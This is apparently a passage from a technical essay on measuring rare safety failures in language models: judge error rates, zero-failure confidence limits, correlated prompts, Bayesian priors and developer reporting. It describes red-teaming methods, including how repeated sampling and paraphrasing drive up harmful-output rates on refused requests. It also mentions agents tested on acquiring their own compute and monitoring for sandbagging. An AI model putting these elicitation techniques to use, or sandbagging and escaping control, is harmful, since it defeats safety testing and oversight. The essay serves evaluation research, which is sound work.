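$$F_{\text{obs}} = S\,F+\epsilon\,(1-F)$$

Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 outputs from two Llama models under attack, and one of the researchers labelled 48 of the outputs as real failures. The table shows four of the judges. Its last column applies the formula to a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, assuming each judge's error rates stay the same.

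| Judge | Failures caught (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Observed rate, true rate 4.6% | Observed rate, true rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 41 | 27 | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% | 4.5% |

At a true failure rate of 4.6%, all four judges report rates within a factor of two of the truth. At 0.01%, their reported rates are 60 to 450 times too high, and nearly everything they flag is a false alarm. A judge overstates the rate when the true rate $F$ is below $\epsilon/(1-S+\epsilon)$. This threshold is about 1.4% for the HarmBench classifier, so it reports too few failures at 4.6% and too many at 0.01%.

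These error rates may be lower on ordinary traffic. Many of OpenAI Moderation's false alarms were refusals of requests about bombs or weapons, which most users never make. But even a very good judge has trouble with rare failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which describes tracking rule-breaking posts at Pinterest, gives the example of a true rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. About half of the judge's flags would be false. If the true rate were one in a million, the false-positive rate stayed the same, and the judge caught 90% of real failures, only about one flag in 1,100 would be real.

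If we know $S$ and $\epsilon$, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$F=\frac{F_{\text{obs}}-\epsilon}{S-\epsilon}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from human-labelled outputs. This works well for common failures if the judge is reasonably good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate becomes unstable when $S$ is close to $\epsilon$, because the denominator is then close to zero.

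The correction doesn't work for rare failures, even with a good judge, because any error in $\epsilon$ produces an almost equal error in $F$. Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 1 in 100,000 would take about ten million labelled outputs.

Having a person read only the outputs the judge flags takes much less time than reading every output. In a test of 100,000 outputs with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the person would read about 100 false alarms plus any real failures the judge caught. A second automated judge can do some of this work, but Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, warn that the benefit disappears if the two judges make the same mistakes. They also warn against recording an output as safe when the judge couldn't score it, since those outputs tend to be the most evasive and severe.

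Reading the flagged outputs doesn't reveal the failures the judge missed. To account for them, a tester can divide the upper limit from a clean test by the judge's sensitivity $S$, because false positives can only raise the observed rate and so $F\le F_{\text{obs}}/S$. If $S$ is zero, the test sets no upper limit. For 10,000 outputs with no flags, a sensitivity of 27% (OpenAI Moderation's in the table) raises the limit from 0.0003 to 0.0011.

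In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's food-ordering agent. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The judge model often recorded such problems. However, the developers had never connected its quality scores to the check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Running more conversations through the same check would have revealed nothing more about those defects.

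A judge's sensitivity is also hard to measure for the failures that matter most. Dobi and colleagues advise estimating the judge's errors on a random part of the same sample, but if failures are rare, that part will probably contain none. The tester then has to use failures from elsewhere, such as a red team's successes, and hope that the judge is equally good at spotting the ones that ordinary prompts produce.

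### Comparing rates from different tests

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two models' attack success rates to judge which is safer makes sense only if both rates estimate comparable quantities and both tests measure them accurately. Published comparisons often fail the first condition, as did the one between a single try per prompt and 392 tries. In another example, the best of 17 attack methods had a reported success rate of 0.88 on a Llama 2 model with about 50 tries per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the requests without any attack, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got 0.83. They used a slightly different judge, but most of the attack's reported success may have come from the number of tries.

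Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee accurate measurement either. Suppose two models each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on the first model, the observed failure rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second, the observed failure rate is 46%. The models would seem to differ by 14 percentage points even though they fail equally often.

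Something similar happened in the Llama test. The human labels gave failure rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, while the HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%. A team using only one of these judges could have declared either model safer, depending on which one it chose. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, which few studies do.

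## What a random test with no failures supports

Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent prompts from a chosen source, samples one output for each, and the chosen judge finds no failures. The upper limit of roughly $3/n$ on the failure rate then applies only to failures that the judge can recognise, on prompts from that source.

### The limit from a clean test

If the failure rate is $F$, each output passes with probability $1-F$, and all $n$ pass with probability $(1-F)^n$. The 95% upper limit $U$ is the failure rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

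$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the $3/n$ rule comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

| Clean outputs | 95% upper limit | Failures per billion outputs at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 30 million |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
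| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A test of 10,000 prompts with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 300,000 in a billion. Lowering that upper limit to one in a billion requires about three billion outputs with no failures, which would take 95 years at one output per second.

Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra outputs. A 99% limit is about $4.6/n$ and a 99.9% limit about $6.9/n$, so a tester can raise the confidence from 95% to 99.9% and keep the same limit with 2.3 times as many outputs. Statistical software often returns a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error on each side and puts the upper end at about $3.7/n$. Either convention is fine if the tester reports which one they used.

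The limit does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below $U$, because that probability also depends on how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test.

### A test with a few failures

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning to $k$ failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=0.05$$

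Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, write this as a quantile of the beta distribution, which is the easiest way to compute it:

$$U=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(0.95;\,k+1,\,n-k)$$

For 10,000 outputs, the limit is 3.0 per 10,000 with no failures, 4.7 with one, 6.3 with two and 10.5 with five.

The textbook interval has zero width after a clean test and is little better after a single failure. With one failure in 10,000, it runs from below zero to about 3 per 10,000, the same upper limit that Clopper–Pearson gives for no failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both zero-width intervals and intervals extending outside the possible range on a real benchmark of 20 questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

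Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide and prefer either the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. But their main simulations also drew the true rate evenly from 0 to 1, so they provide little evidence about very rare failures. After a test with no failures, a one-sided 95% Wilson limit is about $2.7/n$. A model with a failure rate just above that has a 6.7% chance of passing with no failures, so the limit would be wrong more often than the intended 5%. The Bayesian limit is $1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, almost the same as Clopper–Pearson.

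These limits also assume that the tester ran one test and reported it. A model whose failure rate equals the limit has a 5% chance of a clean result in one test, but a 14% chance of at least one clean result in three. Jawad and colleagues faced a similar problem when choosing among many candidate instructions for a model that screens out malicious requests. One of their methods divides the allowed error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the allowed error for each falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the limit for a candidate with no failures rises from $3/n$ to $6/n$. A laboratory can use the same correction if it wants its limits for 20 kinds of harm to all be right at once.

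### Common harms and rare harms

For common harms, a modest benchmark is enough. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, 299 independent prompts have less than a 5% chance of all passing. Of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur audited, seven are at least that large. Kaur's figures for the chance that a test shows nothing are:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
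| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The 520-prompt column is AdvBench, and the largest suite in the audit has 2,100 prompts. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a test on AdvBench would find no failures more than half the time, and a test on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, would find none 73% of the time.

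Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the failure rate is either $p$ or some fraction of it, $rp$. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean test is in the two cases:

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

The new odds of the higher rate are the prior odds multiplied by $\Lambda_0$. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on AdvBench has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, so someone who thought the two equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. For 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

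The required ratio depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of 1/100. With $r=0.5$, reaching it takes 915 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Kaur's two theorems turn this into a boundary. Let $N_{\max}$ be the largest test anyone can afford and $\tau$ the required likelihood ratio. The boundary is at

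$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

Some affordable test would provide enough evidence if it found no failures, but only for harms more common than $p_{\min}$. Varying the prompts more would not lower this limit. With 100,000 prompts, $r=0.5$ and a ratio of only one half, $p_{\min}$ is about 1 in 72,000.

This is close to the $3/n$ rule, since setting $r=0$ and $\tau=0.05$ gives $p_{\min}=3/N_{\max}$. The boundary in the theorem about rare harms therefore depends on the assumed maximum budget of 100,000 prompts. OpenAI's replay of 700,000 conversations, if all were independent, would move it to about 2 in a million. Kaur also points out that a stricter judge, which counts borderline outputs as failures, can make a category common enough to test. The test would then measure a broader kind of failure, though, and a regulator may or may not want to know whether borderline outputs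 are rare.

Kaur compares a clean sheet with a single failure too. For AdvBench, with $r=0.5$, they carry equal evidence when $p$ is about 0.0013. Kaur calls this the crossing rate, and in general it is

$$p^\times\approx\frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

One failure is stronger evidence than a test with no failures only when $p$ is below $p^\times$, or about 0.0013. At a rate of 1%, Kaur calculates that a clean test provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. The two hypotheses then predict an average of 5.2 and 2.6 failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the safer model. A single failure counts against the model only when $p$ is below $2p^\times$, or about 0.0027. A clean test therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when $p$ is between 0.0013 and 0.0027. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which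 no number of clean prompts can disprove.

Comparing two models takes far more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. In Kaur's audit, if a new model halved a 1% failure rate, XSTest, with 250 prompts, would detect the change 15% of the time. HarmBench would detect it 19% of the time, AdvBench 23%, and SafetyBench, with 2,100 prompts, 59%. An 80% chance of detection takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. If the starting rate is 8%, half of the suites are large enough to have that chance of detecting a halving.

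These percentages don't measure the quality of the suites, because Kaur used only their sizes and assumed the failure rates. The suites also don't all measure the same thing. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that a model should answer, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

### Repeated and related prompts

So far we have counted every output as an independent trial. Suppose instead that the 10,000 clean outputs came from 100 prompts, each sampled 100 times. Miller's variance formula implies that another output from one of these prompts usually adds less information than an output from a new prompt.

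A standard correction from survey sampling, which Kaur recommends reporting, gives an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of outputs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts on two outputs to the same prompt. With $m=100$ and $\rho=0.5$, the 10,000 outputs are equivalent to about 198 independent outputs. Putting 198 into the zero-failure formula raises the limit from 0.03% to 1.5%.

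Kaur warns that this last step is only a rough guide, because the correction applies to variance and an effective sample size is not a real count of trials. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the per-prompt failure probabilities follow a beta distribution. In this example, a beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives a limit of about 0.6% instead of 1.5%. The 1.5% limit fits a tested model that fails about half the time on a few prompts and never on the rest. The beta distribution spreads the same failure rate over more prompts, so 100 samples from each would probably have caught a failure.

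A clean test cannot show which of these is right. It can't be used to estimate $\rho$ either, because when every verdict is zero there is no variation to correlate. The tester has to assume a value or take one from a test that did find failures. The clustered standard error, a common adjustment for related questions, is also zero after a clean test. In the small simulated tests that Bowyer and colleagues ran, only a Bayesian model with clusters built in achieved the right coverage, and it requires an assumption about how much the clusters differ.

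Counting prompts instead of outputs avoids having to assume a correlation. If 100 random prompts produce no failures in 100 samples each, then with 95% confidence at most 2.95% of prompts would produce a failure in 100 samples. The failure rate can't be higher than that share. This limit is about 100 times the one calculated by assuming the outputs are independent, and it holds however the failures are spread over prompts.

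Prompts can also be related, because benchmark writers often make many from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 3.4. A clean run on 520 such prompts would support a limit of roughly 1.9%, compared with 0.57% for independent prompts.

Published results can be hard to interpret for the same reason. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, which reported that four of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the failure rate per response, which is closer to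 what users experience.

### Tasks with several steps

Some tests check whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own computing resources, by starting the agent from a prepared state at each step. Because the agent's success is the unwanted outcome, a test is clean if the agent never completes a step. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what a clean test implies about an agent that can keep trying.

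In their example, a task has four steps and the agent has failed ten times at each. The evaluator wants to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. If a failed attempt at a step sends the agent back to the beginning, the test supports this claim for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. A more precise computer-assisted calculation raises that to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the test supports the claim for only 10 attempts.

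The 40 failures are compatible with an 8.8% chance of success at each step, since $0.912^{40}\approx 0.025$. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is about 6 in 100,000. Such a run could start at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the chance of at least one such run is about 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, consecutive or not, and has a chance above 1% with just 11 attempts.

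Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that the agent is never more likely to complete a step in deployment than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Their test does not check this. An agent could violate the assumption by learning from its failed attempts or by finding a route around a step.

### Adding evidence from before the test

A confidence bound uses only the test results, but developers usually know more, such as how an earlier version behaved. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge in a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update the prior with the test results. The result is a probability that the failure rate is below some limit. People often misread a confidence bound as this kind of probability.

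A test with no failures does little to correct a bad prior, however. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider safety software that should have a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, reaching that probability takes 4,602 demands without a failure. But few assessors could justify every detail of a uniform prior. If they keep only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of failure rate (below 1 in 1,000,000, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000), the least favourable prior that matches them requires 46,861 demands without a failure.

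Conservative Bayesian inference is the practice of stating only the beliefs that one can defend and then using the worst prior consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. The main belief is that, with probability $\theta$, the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal $\varepsilon$. After $n$ trials without a failure, the probability that the failure rate is within a looser limit $b$ is at least

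$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

In this worst case, the failure rate is either exactly $\varepsilon$ or just above $b$.

Zhao and colleagues set $b$ at the death rate for human drivers, about 1.1 per 100 million miles, and $\varepsilon$ at a hundredth of that. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the car met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than $b$, and one who was only 10% sure would need 476 million. The classical method, which uses no prior, requires 275 million.

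The same formula works for red-teaming. For a limit of 0.0003 and a goal 100 times lower, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the model meets the goal needs about 2,500 clean outputs. One who is 50% sure needs about 9,900, nearly the same as the classical 10,000, and one who is 10% sure needs about 17,300. Strong prior confidence can therefore cut the test by three quarters, but it must be justified by evidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest getting that evidence from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. There is no obvious equivalent for a language model's own behaviour. The formula never supports a limit below $\varepsilon$, however long the clean record, because the prior doesn't specify how likely lower rates are.

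An update weakens the evidence from earlier tests, even if the new version is probably no worse. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company then updates it. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version drove, because the assessor no longer has any direct reason to think that the new version meets the goal. Developers who update a language model every few weeks have the same problem.

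Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after a failure is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. With the uniform prior, one failure raises the total in their example from 4,602 demands to 9,229.

A long run of tests with no failures can reduce confidence that a system is reliable. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for some doubt about whether the tests are independent. In its example, an assessor is 75% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is at most 1 in 10,000. Tests with no failures raise the assessor's confidence at first, but eventually lower it.

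A longer run without failures can lower confidence that a system meets its reliability goal, because even a system that meets it should fail occasionally. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests. If the tests were all too easy, or the scoring missed failures, a million passes would be unsurprising. As the clean record grows, a flaw in the testing therefore becomes the more likely explanation. If the system might have no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of falling. Salako and Zhao think simple nuclear protection software might have no faults, but they don't consider this possible for a self-driving car that relies on machine learning. A red team with a million clean outputs would benefit from checking its judge on some known failures before reporting an upper limit of 3 in a million on the failure rate.

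### What developers report

Developers rarely publish enough data to compute these limits. Kaur reviewed nine public documents, dated 2023 to 2025, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the documents gave the information about correlation needed to interpret such a rate.

Reporting in late 2026 includes intervals for some tests but not others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card gives 95% intervals for tests on a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page or document try to redirect the model, it gives only success rates, such as 99.79% for resistance to indirect attacks. It also gives a rate of 99.99% on a test of users trying to override higher-priority instructions. That rate could mean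 one failure in 10,000 trials or 100 in a million. If the trials were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.047% in the first case and 0.012% in the second.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note to its alignment section saying that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is correct, and an upper limit on the failure rate would show how much the absence does establish.

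Anthropic similarly reports that one group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from its model Mythos 5.1, and that monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). To turn the second finding into an upper limit on the sandbagging rate, a reader needs the number of completions and the share of cases the monitor catches. If there were a million independent completions and the monitor caught half of all cases, the 95% upper limit would be about 6 in a million.

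## Repeating prompts to look for failures the test missed

A test that finds no failures doesn't rule out failures rarer than its upper limit. To find out whether a model has them, we can take prompts it normally handles well and sample far more outputs than an ordinary test would.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues did this with the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without adding jailbreaks. They first had each of five open models answer every request once using greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. The benchmark's judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as failures.

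| Model | Requests with a failure, one greedy answer | Requests with at least one failure, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer each, Llama-3.1-8B failed on five requests. With 10,000, it failed at least once on about three quarters of them.

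The switch from greedy answers to random ones is probably not the reason. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between the success rates of greedy answers and single random ones. When they sent 100 plain HarmBench requests to the same Llama model at a temperature of 1, the share of requests with at least one failure rose from 12% with one sample per request to 71% with 1,000. For a version of Llama 3 with an extra defence, the share rose from 1% to 13%.

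None of this means that single answers understate the failure rate, which one random answer per prompt estimates without bias. The table counts something else, the share of prompts that fail at least once in $K$ answers, which is the average of $1-(1-p(x))^K$. A request that fails once in 10,000 answers will almost always pass a single-answer test, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) warns that three or fewer samples per prompt hide failures, which is true of how many prompts can fail but not of the average over many prompts. (The same paper describes a sensible precaution, which is to check that repeated outputs are fresh and not copies of one stored answer.)

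The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on greedy answers. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 samples per request, Llama failed at least once on 11% and Qwen on 17%. With 10,000 samples, Llama was worse. Qwen's failures seem to be concentrated in fewer requests, each of which has a higher probability of failure.

### Could the judge's mistakes explain the result?

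Suppose that a model never fails, and that the judge wrongly flags one safe output in 10,000. The share of requests with at least one flag in 10,000 answers would be

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

or about what Qwen scored. A false-positive rate of 1.3 in 10,000 would be enough to produce Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same formula to show that a 1% false-positive rate would flag 39.5% of safe requests within 50 tries.

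Measured false-positive rates for judges are usually far higher than one in 10,000. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), experts checked 270 responses and found that the judge wrongly flagged 10. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 3.7%, which is 10 divided by all 270 responses. But its other figures imply that only about 76 of the responses were safe, so the judge flagged roughly 13% of the safe ones. The rate in the 10,000-answer experiment may well be much lower, since most of those answers were presumably plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

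Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but they report no human check of the flagged outputs. They also estimated failure probabilities a second way, by sampling from a version of the model altered to refuse less and reweighting the outputs to match the original. With 1,000 samples per request, these estimates roughly agree with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. With 500, more requests have a non-zero estimated failure probability than with 1,000 ordinary samples. This is good evidence that the reweighting works, but the same judge scored both sets. The reweighted average converges on the rate at which the judge flags the original model's outputs, including false alarms, so the agreement doesn't show that the flags are right.

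The 100-sample results provide better evidence. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate of 1.3 in 10,000 would produce flags on only 1.3% of requests within 100 samples, but Llama-3.1-8B had flags on 11%. Some requests must therefore have a much higher flag rate than others, either because the model really fails on them or because the judge keeps misreading its answers to them.

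In one of two studies that had people check a judge's flags, Beyer and colleagues asked two people to grade 400 outputs that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The graders confirmed 59% of the flags on greedy answers and 54% of the flags where the judge had flagged only one of many samples. If repeated sampling mostly produced false alarms, they should have confirmed a much smaller share of the lone flags. But these outputs came from prompts under attack, where real failures are more common, and the judge's threshold for flagging was 0.5.

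Like Angell and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues used plain requests, putting 50 of them to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. When the model answered each request once, none of the three judges flagged anything. When it answered each request 100 times, a search for refusal phrases counted 100% of requests as failures, a trained classifier 80%, and a larger language model with written criteria 50%. One researcher, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. Some of the other answers that the phrase search counted as failures were gibberish that contained no refusal phrase.

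These models have failures that a single-answer test misses, and judge error probably doesn't explain most of the effect, at least at 100 samples. The 74% figure is less certain, because at 10,000 samples even a tiny false-positive rate could inflate it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a human audit of thousands of flagged outputs, recommends collecting several flagged outputs per prompt instead of stopping at the first. With one false alarm per 10,000 outputs, only 0.4% of safe prompts would get five or more flags in 10,000 samples. However, requiring five flags makes the test less sensitive, because a prompt would need a failure probability of about 9 in 10,000 to have a 95% chance of reaching five. Reading the flagged outputs avoids this loss of sensitivity and may not take long. At that false-positive rate, 313 requests with 10,000 answers each would produce about 313 false alarms among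 more than three million outputs.

### Rewording the request

Users rarely send the exact wording in a benchmark. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase each request 25 times, without telling it to get around safeguards. Grok-3 refused four requests, which left 309. They then used the reweighting method to estimate the failure probability of each version.

Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst of the 25 rewrites raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Phi-4's rose from about 1 in a million to 19%, and Qwen's from 1 in 5,000 to 45%.

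Comparing one original prompt with the worst of 25 rewrites exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. The rewrites also aren't always equivalent to the original. In one published example, a customer wants to dispute a credit card charge, and the rewrite drops the admission that the customer is trying to trick the shop, so helping with it is arguably less harmful.

The effect does show up in fresh samples, though. On 100 requests with 100 ordinary samples each, the share with at least one failure was:

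| Model | Original wording | Worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would account for only 1% of requests here, and the rate would have to be nearly 1% for false alarms alone to account for 61%. Some judge error could still have affected the result through the choice of rewrites, because picking the highest estimate favours wordings whose harmless answers the judge mistakes for harmful ones.

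If the estimates for the xenophobia request are roughly right, sampling the original wording 10,000 times would have about a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in Llama-3.1-8B, while sampling each of the 25 rewrites once would have at least a 28% chance.

### Larger models and ordinary prompts

The experiment is weak evidence of how often people meet such failures. The benchmark's designers chose the requests because a model should refuse them, so the 74% is not a share of ordinary prompts. The models were also small, with at most about 14 billion parameters, and they answered without a separate reasoning stage. Each conversation was a single turn. Larger models might have fewer hidden failures, or might have them only in long conversations, and we can't determine which from this experiment.

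OpenAI's production figures for GPT-5.4 are more relevant to a large model in real use because they include kinds of failure that the company's fixed test missed.

Models also make mistakes on easy questions, where scoring is less of a problem because the answers are clear. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When a family counted as correct only if the model got every variant right on every try, their average fell to 85.8%.

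Much of this drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. The result still shows that leading models, like the small ones, can pass a question once and fail it, or a close variant, on another try. It doesn't give a rate for harmful text, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

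### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose we can afford $T$ outputs, and have to choose between more prompts ($n$) and more samples per prompt ($K$), with $nK=T$. For the failure rate, Miller's variance formula becomes

$$\frac{K\,\mathrm{Var}[p(x)]+\mathbb{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{T}$$

Raising $K$ only makes this larger, so the best choice is one sample per prompt and as many prompts as possible. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a similar average, assuming that new prompts are independent and free. For a model that always fails on 1% of prompts, 10,000 prompts with one sample each give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, while 100 prompts with 100 samples each give 1 percentage point.

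More prompts are also better for finding prompts that fail, which is perhaps surprising after the 10,000-answer experiment. The expected number of distinct failing prompts is

$$n\,\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p(x))^K\right]\le nK\,F=TF$$

and one sample per prompt reaches the maximum, $TF$. In the same example, the broad test would find about 100 failing prompts and the deep one about 1. If the model instead failed 1% of the time on every prompt, the numbers would be 100 and 63.

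After the test, repeats are useful for estimating how often a particular prompt fails. If a test of 1,000 prompts finds ten failures, sampling each failing prompt ten more times will almost certainly distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt from one that always fails on a few prompts. The first model would fail on about one of the 100 new outputs, and the second would fail on all of them. We should not pool the new samples with the original failures, because we picked each prompt for having failed.

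Repeats can also save money when new prompts are expensive, for example because an expert has to write them. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a paper on training models from human preferences, considers a version of this problem in which the model must process each new prompt before it can answer. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and each output costs $c_o$ to generate and judge, the variance is lowest at about

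$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_o}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{\mathrm{Var}[p(x)]}}$$

If the two variance terms are equal and a prompt costs 100 times as much as an output, the best number of samples per prompt is ten. If people have to judge every output, $c_o$ rises and the best number falls toward one.

A tester has to estimate the variance terms from a pilot or an earlier test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a pilot of 30 multiple-choice questions to divide a budget between questions, wordings and repeats. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so its method added all 170 remaining questions before any new wordings. The rewrite experiment suggests the same order for red-teaming, so if the list of requests is fixed, a tester should usually try new wordings before repeating the old ones.

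However, a pilot can mislead when failures are rare. *Position* (2025), a paper on building AI evaluations around a theory of capability, proposes sampling every question a few times and then taking more samples of those whose results vary most. A prompt with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would almost certainly pass every time in the pilot, so its estimated variance would be zero and it would get no more samples.

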